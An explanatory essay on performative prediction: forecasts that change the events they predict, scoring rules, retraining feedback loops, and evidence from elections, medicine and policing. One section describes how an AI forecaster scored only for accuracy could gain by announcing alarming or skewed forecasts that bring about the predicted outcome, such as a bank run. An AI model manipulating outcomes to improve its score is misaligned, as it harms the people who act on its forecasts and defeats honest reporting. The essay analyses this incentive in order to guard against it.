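A correct public forecast exists even when people react to it, as long as their reactions are continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast causes only a tiny change in the outcome. Herbert Simon showed this for elections in 1954, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed it for prices the same year. A pollster who corrects a forecast for the way voters will react to it therefore needn't keep correcting it forever, even though each corrected forecast causes a different reaction.

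For a yes-or-no event, the proof is short. Let *f*(*q*) be the probability of the event after someone announces the probability *q*. If the announcement is 0%, the true probability can't be lower, so *f*(*q*) − *q* is zero or positive. If the announcement is 100%, the true probability can't be higher, so *f*(*q*) − *q* is zero or negative. If *f* is continuous, *f*(*q*) − *q* must therefore equal zero for some *q*. Announcing that *q* gives a self-consistent forecast, meaning that the probability is correct once people have reacted to it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general theorem to extend the result to any number of outcomes.

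The proof doesn't show where that point is. To find it, a forecaster has to know how people will react, which may be harder than forecasting the flu.

A forecast that comes true may have changed the result. Suppose a candidate would lose with 48% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. A published forecast of 54% might attract just enough people who like to back a winner to give her 54%. Simon argued that there is always at least one forecast that would still be accurate after publication and would leave the winner unchanged, but that other such forecasts may elect the candidate who would otherwise have lost. The pollster would look equally accurate in both cases.

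### Which number the hospital needs

Suppose the no-action risk is 40% if the authority says nothing. If it announces a probability *q*, people become more cautious and the risk falls to 0.40 − 0.5*q*. Announcing 40% lowers the risk to 20%, so the announced figure is twice the true one. If the authority announces 20% instead, fewer people change their plans and the risk is 30%. The forecast is self-consistent when *q* = 0.40 − 0.5*q*, so *q* = 0.40 ÷ 1.5, or about 27%.

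Both figures are correct: 40% applies without a warning and 27% applies with one. The table uses them to show the average cost of each combination of choices. It leaves out the downsides of the warning itself, such as harm to seriously ill people who stay at home.

| | Beds closed | Beds open |
|---|---|---|
| No public warning | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Public warning of 27% | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The authority has to compare the two risks to decide whether to warn the public. The warning saves 1.33 units if the beds stay closed and 0.67 if they open, so it is worth issuing alongside the beds only if it costs less than 0.67. The authority should base its decision about the beds on the 40% risk if it plans to stay silent and the 27% risk if it plans to issue the warning. Opening them saves 1 unit without the warning and 0.33 with it. An ambulance service that plans its week after the warning has gone out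 should use the 27% risk, or about 13% if the beds are open too.

Here the authority should open the beds either way, because both risks exceed the 20% decision threshold. If people reacted more strongly, so that the risk fell to 0.40 − 1.5*q*, the self-consistent forecast would be 16%, which is below the threshold. The warning would keep away enough people that the beds would not be worth opening, and an authority that still used the 40% would waste money on them.

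### When no forecast can come true

The existence proof fails when people's response to a forecast jumps, as it does at a decision threshold. Suppose the risk of an overload is 30% if the authority does nothing, and the authority opens the beds, which halves the risk, whenever the forecast is 20% or higher. A forecaster asked only for the chance of an overload cannot give a correct answer, because any forecast of 20% or higher lowers the risk to 15% and any lower forecast leaves it at 30%.

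The same thing happens whenever the no-action risk is at least 20% but below 40%, which is where the authority most needs help. Asking for the no-action risk avoids the problem, because that risk doesn't depend on what the authority does with the answer.

A reader's comment under *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes a different kind of jump, caused by a friend who is determined to prove you wrong about their half-marathon time. The comment also points out that a forecaster who must name a category, such as the winner of an election, has less room to adjust than one who gives a number. If voters always turned against the predicted winner, naming any winner would be wrong, but a forecast of 50% might be right.

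### Why a forecaster rewarded for accuracy may prefer a disaster

People's reactions can also mean that several different forecasts would each be accurate if published, so a forecaster could honestly give any of them. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI forecaster's probability that a bank will suffer a run. If it prints 5%, depositors stay calm and the risk really is 5%. If it prints 98%, almost everyone rushes to withdraw their money and the risk really is 98%.

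A self-consistent forecast *q* has an expected Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. This is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the alarming one, which scores better because 98% is closer to certainty than 5% is. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy therefore does better by announcing the run, even though this ruins the bank.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. This guarantee assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption.

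Without that assumption, the best-scoring forecast usually isn't honest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one forecast is self-consistent but another gets a better expected score. Under fairly mild conditions on how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

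The surge-bed warning is one of these cases. The self-consistent forecast of 27% has an expected Brier score of 0.196. If the forecaster announces 32.5% instead, people become more cautious and the risk falls to about 24%. The forecast is now almost 9 points too high, but its expected score improves to 0.189, because an overload has become less likely and the outcome is easier to predict. For the Brier score, the best announcement between 0% and 100% satisfies:

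*q* − *f*(*q*) = *f*′(*q*) × (*q* − 0.5)

Here *f*′(*q*) measures how strongly the risk reacts to the forecast, and it is −0.5 in the hospital's case. The incentive to mislead is therefore zero if nobody reacts and strongest when people react strongly and the forecast is far from 50%.

The bank-run example used by Oesterheld and colleagues has three self-consistent forecasts, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. But under their formula for how depositors react, forecasting a run at 100% would score 0.054, better than any of the three honest forecasts, even though the bank would still have a 5% chance of avoiding one.

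They also generated random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes and found the best-scoring forecast in 948 cases. These forecasts were on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers. These are toy examples, so the figure doesn't show how far off real forecasts would be.

A different scoring rule can solve part of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to construct a rule for yes-or-no events that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired, if there is a known limit on how strongly people react to the forecast. But the stakes become very uneven. A human forecaster might gain or lose millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. No proper scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast that close to the truth when there are three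 or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a yes-or-no model and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome within that model.

So far this section has described what a scoring rule rewards, which may not be what today's AI forecasters do. A system trained on events that had already happened couldn't improve its score by influencing them, so that training gives it no incentive to learn to do so. The incentive appears when developers reward a system for live forecasts that people read and act on. The system would also need some ability to predict how readers react, but it wouldn't need a plan, because training can strengthen any habit that happens to score well.

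In theory, prediction markets are less exposed to the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if every trader has only a small influence on the price, the market settles close to a self-consistent forecast, because no trader gains much by using the price to change the event. A trader who can change the event in some other way is more dangerous. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, a collection of cases on an online forum, gives the example of a chief executive who bets against her own company and then ruins it. Rules against insider trading exist partly to prevent this.

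### Retraining on a world the model has changed

Companies often retrain forecasting systems on new outcomes. If a system's own forecasts have influenced those outcomes, each new version learns partly from the effects of the previous one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of this situation. In one of its examples, a bank charges a higher interest rate to people it expects to default on a loan, which makes repayment harder and default more likely.

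Ordinary machine learning looks for the model settings θ that give the smallest average error on data from a fixed distribution, meaning a fixed pattern of cases and outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution *D*(θ) that depends on the model in use. If ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the model's error on a case *Z*, two different models can now claim to be the best:

- A performatively stable model θₛ has the smallest average ℓ(*Z*; θ) of any model when the cases come from *D*(θₛ), the world that results from using θₛ.
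- A performatively optimal model θₒ has the smallest average ℓ(*Z*; θ) when each model faces cases from its own *D*(θ).

A stable model stays the same when it is retrained on the data that results from its use. An optimal model has the lowest error of any model once in use, but retraining may change it, because another model might fit the resulting data better. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that neither property implies the other.

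A coin-toss example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose that, for one of two types of coin, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A model that ignores its own influence forecasts 70%, but the chance of heads is then 74%. The stable model forecasts 75%, and the chance of heads is then exactly 75%. The optimal model forecasts about 83%, although the chance of heads is then 77%. Its squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated forecast makes the toss more predictable. The same incentive led the hospital's forecaster to announce 32.5%.

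Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if people react weakly enough, specifically if ε < γ ÷ β. The sensitivity ε measures how much the data shift when the model's settings change, the smoothness β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change, and the convexity γ measures how sharply the error rises away from its lowest point. When the inequality holds, each round of retraining leaves the model at most εβ ÷ γ times as far from the stable one as before. If it fails, or if the error lacks this smoothness or convexity, retraining may never settle.

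For a single probability scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if a 1-point change in the forecast moves the risk by less than 1 point. In the hospital's original example, each extra point in the forecast lowers the risk by half a point. If the authority first announces 40%, then always announces the risk that followed its last forecast, its forecasts are 40%, 20%, 30%, 25%, 27.5% and so on, approaching about 27%. If each extra point instead lowers the risk by 1.5 points, announcing 40% keeps so many people away that the risk falls to zero. The authority then forecasts 0%, everyone comes back, and the risk returns to 40%. The forecasts alternate between 40% and 0% forever, even though a forecast of 16% would be self-consistent.

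In practice, retraining also has to work with limited data. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) considers a forecaster who must decide after each new observation whether to release an updated model. Releasing updates too often can shift the data so much that the model doesn't settle, but a forecaster who never releases one can't learn how people react to it. A hospital that refits its warning system after every bad week could therefore end up with less reliable forecasts than one that waits for several months of data.

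A stable model can still do harm. Suppose a group of borrowers would default 10% of the time at the normal interest rate and 30% of the time at a high one, and the bank charges the high rate to anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. A model that predicts 10% is stable, because these borrowers pay the normal rate and 10% of them default. A model that predicts 30% is also stable, because the same borrowers then pay the high rate and 30% of them default. Retraining on the results gives the bank back whichever model it started with, and the calibration table looks perfect in both cases.

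Choosing the optimal model wouldn't reliably protect the borrowers either, because it minimises prediction error, not defaults. In this example, the model that predicts 10% has the lower error. But if the high rate drove 95% of the borrowers into default, the model that caused those defaults would be the most accurate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when people react only weakly and the error behaves regularly, but this result is about accuracy and doesn't show that either model is good for the people affected.

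### Evidence from elections

In 2020, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes reported experiments in which people who saw a candidate's probability of winning were more certain of the result than people who saw the expected share of the vote. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 53% of the vote, with a typical error of 2 points, the candidate's probability of winning is about 93%. Someone who mistakes that probability for a share of the vote will think a close race is one-sided.

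In a second experiment, participants played an election game in which they paid to vote and earned money if their side won. They voted less often when the forecast strongly favoured one side. This is evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled which forecasts the players saw, but a game with small payments is very different from a national election. The researchers also found that people who expected a decisive result in 2016 were less likely to report having voted. That link could have other causes, such as a lack of interest in politics.

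*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* suggests that overconfident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 may have lowered turnout enough to make her lose. The post supports this only with vote totals from 2016 and 2020, which can't separate the effect of forecasts from everything else that changed. It also gives a better-documented case from the same election. The FBI's director, James Comey, later acknowledged that he had assumed Clinton would win, and that this was a factor in his decision to tell Congress, days before the vote, that he had reopened an investigation into her emails. Forecasts may therefore have influenced the election through Comey's decision as well as through turnout, although nobody can tell how much they shaped his assumption.

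### Evidence from medicine and public health

Doctors who act on a medical prediction can change the outcome it predicts. In 2025, Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model can harm patients and still be good at distinguishing those who do well from those who do badly. Their result is mathematical, so it doesn't show how many hospitals have such a model.

Suppose a hospital treats two groups of 100 patients. With treatment, 70 survive in the first group and 40 in the second. A model learns these figures, and doctors use it to reserve the treatment for patients with better prospects. Without treatment, only 20 patients in the second group survive, so 20 more patients die because the hospital introduced the model.

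A common measure of such a model is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. That chance rose from 65% to 75% after the doctors started using the model, so a hospital that judged the model by this measure would conclude that it was working better.

The calibration table would show a problem at first, since the model predicted 40% survival in the second group and only 20% survived. But if the hospital retrained the model, the model would predict 20%, the doctors would continue to withhold the treatment, and the table would no longer show a problem. The model would then be performatively stable. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have changed anything that matters to its predictions, which makes it useless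 for deciding on treatment. A hospital should therefore judge a model by whether patients do better with it, ideally in a randomised trial.

The best-known self-defeating forecast in public health dates from 2014, when researchers projected that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa might reach 1.4 million cases by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop it. The true number was far lower, and people later described the projection as a "call to arms" that helped to bring about the international response. It may therefore have helped prevent the cases it predicted. But it could also have been too high even without that response, and governments might have acted anyway. The low number of cases doesn't settle whether the projection made a difference, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the response.

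The other cases in the post are weaker evidence because they were chosen to illustrate the problem and none has a comparison group. In one, traders on the prediction market PredictIt were said to be behind a fake poll in which the singer Kid Rock led a sitting senator by 30% to 26%. The senator's price fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Kid Rock shared the poll and later said he would take a hard look at running, so the fake poll may have made him a more plausible candidate. In another, a commenter reports that option prices moved towards the Black–Scholes formula after its publication. The formula may have changed how traders behaved, but it also showed them how to profit from mispriced options.

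### How much AI forecasts change events

Hardly anyone has measured whether forecasts from language models change the events they predict. Xu and colleagues conclude in their August 2026 survey that existing evaluations don't yet establish such effects, even in markets, where people would most expect them. Some evaluations use historical simulations, in which prices can't respond to a forecast made years later. The live tests that could detect a response haven't reported results yet.

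Critics of prediction don't think society should wait for those results. In their view, a powerful organisation that acts on its predictions partly creates the future it claims to foresee. Perdomo and colleagues mention crime forecasts that influence where police patrol. If the police then record more offences in those places only because more officers are there to see them, the records will seem to confirm the forecast. In their paper on training language models to forecast, Lee and colleagues worry about a system that has learned to underestimate growth in historically marginalised regions. Investors who believed it would stay away, and the lack of investment would keep growth low. Lee and colleagues also point out that an AI forecast of recession could damage investors' confidence and so contribute to one.

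The usual reply is that most forecasts reach too few people to affect the outcome. This point appears even in the essay warning about self-defeating predictions. Forecasts of when the sun will swallow the Earth have no effect on the sun, and the footballer Mohamed Salah doesn't stop trying to score because people expect Liverpool to win. A prediction that comes true may also have been accurate without influencing the outcome. Research on teachers' expectations, once a famous example of self-fulfilling prophecy, has mostly found small or moderate effects on pupils, and several classic studies failed to replicate.

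The reply is convincing for most questions people ask AI forecasters today. A private estimate of next month's inflation, for example, won't change inflation. The reply is much less convincing when one reader controls the outcome. A forecast read only by the bank in the example above can still change the interest rate, because the bank sets it, and Comey's own belief about who would win was enough to influence what he did. Forecasts that have little influence individually can also change an outcome together if a million people ask the same system whether their bank is safe and get the same answer.

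A user can judge the danger by asking who will see the forecast, what they could do about the event, and whether that would make it more or less likely. The plain forecast is fine if nobody who sees it can affect the event. Otherwise, the user needs one of the remedies below.

### Remedies

The most widely useful remedy is to give a separate forecast for each response. The authority could announce that the risk of overload is about 40% if people carry on as usual and about 27% if they respond as they have to past warnings. Both figures can remain correct however people react, whereas 40% alone would soon look like a false alarm. The essay on self-defeating predictions recommends this for climate change and pandemics, where scientists may fear that people will be less willing to take countermeasures if the forecast already assumes them. Separate forecasts let scientists be accurate while still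 showing how high the risk is without countermeasures.

Conditional forecasts must still describe the effects of the response itself, because warnings tend to go out in bad weeks. They can also give the forecaster a new reason to mislead. Oesterheld and colleagues review research on decisions that depend on such forecasts. Suppose the forecaster finds overloads easier to predict when the beds are open. It can exaggerate the risk of overload with the beds closed. The authority will then open them, and nobody will find out whether the exaggerated figure was right. One proposed solution is for the authority to occasionally choose at random whether to open the beds, so that either forecast might be tested.

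Another approach is to ask what would happen if nobody published the forecast. In the hospital's case, the answer is 40%, which the authority needs to decide whether a warning is worthwhile. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier proposals to have AI systems predict worlds that their predictions can't influence. If developers score the system only on forecasts that stay unpublished, manipulating the public can't improve its score. But such a forecast is misleading once the warning is out, and an ambulance service that relied on it would prepare for too many patients.

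The authority could also restrict or delay the release of the forecast. If only the managers see it, the public can't react, and the 40% forecast remains correct apart from the effect of the managers' own actions. Sealing a forecast with a third party until the event is over works well for checking a vendor's track record but poorly for handling a warning. In the example, withholding the forecast leads to a loss of 1.33 units a week if the beds are closed, and people may reasonably object that the authority hid a danger from them. Restricted forecasts can also leak, and in a market, anyone who sees them early can profit at other people's expense.

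The best way to find out how people react to a public warning is to randomise whether one is issued. In weeks when the case for a warning is evenly balanced, the authority could toss a coin to decide, then compare how often a hospital gets more patients than its ordinary staff can look after in weeks with and without a warning. To reliably detect a fall from 40% of weeks to 27%, it would need about 190 weeks of each kind, which would take one hospital more than seven years. Twenty hospitals in separate areas could do it in about 19 weeks if their outbreaks were independent, and would need longer if they weren't.

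Such a trial withholds some useful warnings, so the authority would need ethical approval and a rule for stopping early. It could reduce the harm by randomising only the timing, so that some areas hear on Friday and others on Monday, but this would measure only the effect of the extra days. It should not randomise the number, because that would mean publishing forecasts it knew to be wrong. Until someone runs a trial like this, the 0.5 in the hospital's formula is a guess, and the authority should check whether its decision would change if people reacted half as much or twice as much.

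## Scoring forecasts after people have acted on them

At the end of the winter, the authority wants to know how accurate its AI forecaster was, which it would normally check by comparing the forecasts with what happened. The system predicted the risk if the surge beds stayed closed, but the authority opened them whenever that risk looked high, so the outcomes reflect the effect of opening the beds as well as the original risk.

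### How prevented overloads come to look like false alarms

Suppose the system correctly gives a no-action risk of 40% in each of 100 weeks. The authority opens the beds every week, which prevents half of the 40 overloads that would otherwise occur. The beds cost 100 units and the 20 remaining overloads cost 200, so the total is 300.

In the other 80 weeks, there is no overload. Sixty would have been quiet anyway, and in 20 the beds prevented an overload, but nobody can tell which weeks are which, so a critic could call all 80 false alarms.

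An analyst who compares the forecasts of 40% with the observed 20% will conclude that they were twice as high as they should have been. The Brier score (lower is better) also favours the worse forecaster when the beds are open. The correct forecasts score 0.20, and forecasts of 20% would have scored 0.16. If the beds had stayed closed, the correct forecasts would have scored 0.24 and forecasts of 20% would have scored 0.28.

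If the analyst recalibrates the system, its 40% becomes 20%. This no longer exceeds the decision threshold, so the beds stay closed.

| | Forecast after any correction | Beds | Overloads | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 warnings | 40% | open | 20 | 300 |
| Next 100, after recalibration | 20% | closed | 40 | 400 |

At the next review, the analyst will find twice as many overloads as the corrected forecasts implied and will undo the correction. An authority that refits its formula to the latest results at each review could switch back and forth like this for years.

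When people act on a forecast to prevent what it predicts, the forecaster looks less accurate the more effective the action is. Suppose a hospital adds beds after each of 100 forecasts that give a 40% chance of overload. If the forecasts are correct, about 40 overloads would happen without the extra beds. If the beds prevent 90% of those, only about four happen, and the 40% forecasts look much too high.

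### Evidence from medicine

In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue that the more effective a model and the treatments it prompts are, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. They warn that refitting isn't always the right response, and propose including the treatments in the model.

In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) agree about the problem but say that adding treatments to an ordinary model isn't enough. The model should estimate a patient's risk if nobody intervenes, which requires causal methods. Otherwise, it may class high-risk patients as low-risk, as the earlier model did with asthma patients. Updating a successful model makes this worse, because more of the new data comes from patients the model helped.

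Both papers rely on argument rather than data. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated the size of the effect by simulating the use of such models on 130,000 intensive-care admissions. They set each model to flag 90% of the patients who would die, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. Models retrained once on outcomes they had influenced lost 9–39% of their specificity. If a model had correctly left 80 of every 100 survivors unflagged, losing a quarter of its specificity would raise its false alarms from 20 to 40.

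Acting on one model's predictions can also make another model less accurate. In a simulated hospital, a new model for predicting deaths lost 8–15% of its specificity if the hospital was already using a model for kidney injury, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28%. No method of updating the models worked in every setting. These figures depend on assumptions about how often doctors follow a model's advice and how well the treatments work, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

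A model can look less accurate after people act on its predictions. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated doctors treating some of the patients flagged by a published model. The model's predictions stayed the same, but its measured accuracy fell sharply as treatment became more common and more effective. In further simulations, when the share of patients who received treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed share of alerts followed by the predicted event was off by about 65%.

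A falling score can even be a good sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) considers a simple case with two kinds of patient in fixed proportions. Suppose a hospital that used to treat nobody starts treating the patients with a high predicted risk. If the model becomes worse at separating patients who have the bad outcome from those who don't, the treatment is helping. If it becomes better at this, the treatment is doing harm. If the hospital used to treat everybody, the opposite is true. A hospital that withdraws a model only because its accuracy has fallen may therefore be withdrawing one that helps patients.

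All of these results come from arguments, proofs and simulations. Nobody seems to have counted how often hospitals have abandoned or wrongly corrected a sound model for this reason.

### When people see only the outcomes they look for

A bad forecast can also appear accurate if it determines where people look. Suppose 10% of the patients on each of two wards carry a drug-resistant infection. An AI forecaster wrongly rates ward A as much riskier, so staff test 90 patients there and 10 on ward B. They find nine infections on ward A and one on ward B, which seems to confirm the forecast. If the system learns from these counts, it will continue to rate ward A as riskier.

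The best-known example is predictive policing, which uses crime forecasts to decide where to send patrols. The software learns from both residents' calls and crimes that officers discover on patrol, so patrols can generate records that lead to more patrols in the same places.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used the program PredPol to find drug crime. According to *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), the program kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from estimates of drug use based on public-health data. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes these neighbourhoods as predominantly Black.

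Ensign and colleagues prove why this can happen. In their model, an urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day, an officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and puts the ball back. If she discovers a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the split of patrols eventually settles at a random level that depends on the original records. A district that starts with two-thirds of the records keeps two-thirds of the patrols on average, however long the process runs. If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B, almost all patrols eventually go to B, although it would get only 52% if patrols were split in proportion to crime.

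B's takeover can take a very long time. If both districts start with the same large number of records, B gets two-thirds of the patrols only after A's records have grown about a thousandfold. Real software may speed this up, since PredPol sends officers to the areas with the highest predictions instead of dividing patrols in proportion. Still, if crime rates are similar, the bias in the original records may do more harm than the takeover.

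Calls from residents weaken the loop but don't remove it. If the software gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives district B about 54% of the patrols. If discovered crimes get 95% of the weight, B gets 71%. Ensign and colleagues also show how to change the software's input data so that it learns the true rates.

The hospital can avoid the mistake by comparing infections per test, which gives 10% for both wards, and by testing some patients at random on every ward. Lenders have a similar problem because they see defaults only among people who received loans. A forecast can also change which measurements people take. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* points out that once a clinic starts using a model, staff are far more likely to record the measurements it needs. A missing blood test may once have meant that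 a doctor wasn't worried, but it loses that meaning if staff start ordering the test for everyone.

### Recovering a fair score

The simplest solution, as in the trial described earlier, is for the authority to count the weeks in which more patients needed beds than the ordinary staff could have looked after. Opening the beds doesn't change that number. The authority would find about 40 such weeks in the 100, and the forecasts of 40% would look right. This doesn't work for a treatment that prevents the illness itself, or for a public warning that keeps patients away. In those cases, the authority has to find another way to learn what would have happened without the action.

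**Logging the forecast, the action and the reason.** A log can't show what would have happened without the action, but other methods depend on it. Suppose 20 overloads follow 100 forecasts of a 40% chance of overload. If the log shows that staff opened extra beds every time, the forecasts may have been right, but if staff never opened them, the forecasts were too high. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that hospitals keep track of everyone whose care a prediction has affected. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, add that hospitals should measure how consistently staff follow a model's advice.

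The authority could leave the beds closed in a small, randomly chosen share of the weeks with a warning, and score the system on those weeks. It would need about 36 such weeks to reliably distinguish a true risk of 40% from one of 20%. Those weeks would cost an extra 36 units and allow about seven overloads that the beds would have prevented. If one warning in ten went without beds, this would take 360 warnings, so several hospitals would have to share the work. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) shows how to get more information from such a trial by also using the cases in which people acted, reweighted to resemble cases without the action. In the paper's tests, this method picked the better model more often than using only the cases without the action.

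It would be unethical to withhold the beds if there were enough for everyone and good evidence that they prevented serious harm. Ansari and colleagues note that even withholding a model's output becomes harder to justify once clinicians rely on it as part of normal care. A random choice is easier to defend if nobody knows whether the action works, or if some hospitals must go without anyway because there aren't enough nurses. Choosing at random also does little harm in weeks when the forecast is close to the threshold, because acting and not acting are then nearly equally good. But a trial limited to those weeks provides no evidence about forecasts of 40%.

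Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest randomising whole units or hospitals to use the model or not, which shows whether patients do better with it. They warn that such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by then. This problem is even worse for a language model that the vendor replaces every few months.

One option is to score only the weeks when nobody acted. This needs no extra resources, but those weeks aren't typical. If the authority always opens the beds when the forecast is above 20%, it can't check those forecasts against weeks when the beds stayed closed. If managers use their own judgement, the weeks when the beds stay closed will mostly be those in which they saw less danger.

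Suppose the system forecasts a 40% risk of overload in each of 100 weeks. In 50 of them, the wards look calm and the true risk is 20%. In the other 50, they look strained and the true risk is 60%. Managers keep the beds closed in 40 of the calm weeks and 10 of the strained ones. Overloads follow in 8 of those 40 calm weeks and 6 of those 10 strained ones, or 28% of the weeks with beds closed. The 40% forecast therefore looks too high in those weeks, even though it matches the average risk across all 100.

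The analyst can correct this if managers logged how the wards looked. She counts each closed calm week 1.25 times and each closed strained week five times, so that each group again represents 50 weeks. That gives 10 + 30 = 40 overloads in 100 weeks. The estimate is rough because 30 of the 40 overloads are extrapolated from ten strained weeks. The method also fails if managers noticed something important that they didn't log. Chen and colleagues point out that such reweighting is impossible when a fixed threshold decides every case.

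**Estimating the outcome without action.** If good trials show that the beds prevent half of all overloads, the authority can divide the observed 20% overload rate by 0.5, the share not prevented, to get a no-action risk of 40%. This estimate depends heavily on how effective the beds are. If they prevent only 30% of overloads, the no-action risk was about 29%. The threshold for opening the beds would then be 33% instead of 20%, so they weren't worth opening. With 20 overloads in 100 weeks with the beds open, opening them is worthwhile only if they prevent more than a third of overloads.

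Ansari and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this calculation. They estimate how much a model changes doctors' behaviour and how much the resulting treatments change outcomes, then work out how accurate the model would have looked if it had not influenced treatment. The method recovered the true accuracy in their simulations. It assumes that the records include everything important that affects both treatment and outcome, which nobody can test. It also assumes that the model affects decisions only through its alerts, so its estimate would be wrong if a manager who sees an 18% forecast calls in an extra nurse without opening the beds.

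Such estimates can also be circular. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) acknowledges that its main checks assume its estimated treatment effects are correct. An alternative check didn't need that assumption, but it relied on others that the data didn't support.

A fixed threshold does allow a useful comparison between weeks just below it and weeks just above it. Weeks with forecasts of 19% and 21%, for example, are nearly alike, except that the beds are open only in the second group. If overloads follow 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, the beds probably prevent about half of the overloads. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this method, called regression discontinuity, to models that change as new data arrives. The comparison fails if managers adjust the inputs to push a forecast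 over the threshold. Reliably detecting a difference of this size also takes about 200 weeks of records on each side of the threshold, so a single hospital would have to pool its records with others.

For surge beds, the best choice is to compare the number of patients with what ordinary staffing could handle, because this needs no trial and little guesswork. Where the action changes the event itself, a small randomized comparison gives the strongest evidence, if it is ethical. If it isn't, the authority has to rely on an estimate of the action's effect and should check whether its decision would change across the plausible range of effects.

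### What to record when the forecaster is a language model

An ordinary statistical model usually gives the same answer for the same inputs. An AI forecaster's answer can change because the vendor replaced the model, someone edited the prompt, or a search returned different pages. Without a record of all three, nobody can explain later why the forecasts improved or got worse.

The authority should save the exact model version and settings, the full prompt with any attached files, the time of the forecast and the answer from every run. It should keep copies of the sources, not just links, because publishers change their pages. Researchers often leave out such details. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which didn't describe the software that controlled the model's searches and tools.

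A language model can also learn from misleading outcomes without retraining. If the authority attaches last winter's report, which lists 20 overloads in 100 high-risk weeks, the system may use 20% as its base rate. News stories about a feared crisis that didn't happen could have the same effect. The prompt should therefore include the dates when the beds were open and the number of weeks in which patients exceeded ordinary staffing.

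After an update, the authority should test the old and new versions side by side on upcoming weeks, since in a backtest on last winter's questions the new version may have had access to the outcomes. It can compare the two versions' forecasts before the outcomes are known. If the forecasts fall on the same side of the threshold in 29 of 30 weeks, the update has hardly affected the decision so far. If they fall on opposite sides in eight, the old version's track record is weak evidence of how well the new one forecasts, and the authority should keep using the old version until it has tested the new one. Either way, it should score each version separately.

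### A one-page log and reasons to stop

The log can fit on one page. This example shows a week in which the beds prevented an overload.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Risk of an overload from 11 to 17 January if the beds stay closed |
| Time of forecast | 8 January, 16:00 |
| System | Exact model version, settings and saved prompt |
| Sources | Saved copies of the infection and staffing reports, with dates |
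| AI forecast | 38%, 41% and 41% in three runs; average 40% |
| Manager's own estimate, made first | 30% |
| Final probability and threshold | 37%; threshold 20% |
| Action and reason | Opened the beds on Monday with full staffing, because the risk exceeded the threshold |
| Random choice? | No |
| Who saw the forecast | Managers only; no public warning |
| Outcome | No overload, but on Wednesday more patients needed beds than the ordinary staff could have looked after |
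| Scoring | Count the week as an overload for the no-action forecast |

The authority should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the system. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends that hospitals set criteria for spotting a serious decline, then decide whether to correct, retrain or temporarily withdraw the model, and test it again before continuing. For the surge beds, any of these would be a good reason to pause:

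- Too many overloads follow low forecasts. If the beds stayed closed, the action can't have distorted these outcomes. When forecasts average 10% over 100 separate weeks, chance alone would produce 17 or more overloads only about 2% of the time.
- After a long enough trial, the system's no-action forecasts are no more accurate than the long-run average.
- The vendor changes the model without notice or won't identify the version.
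- The log has so many gaps that nobody can tell when the beds were open.
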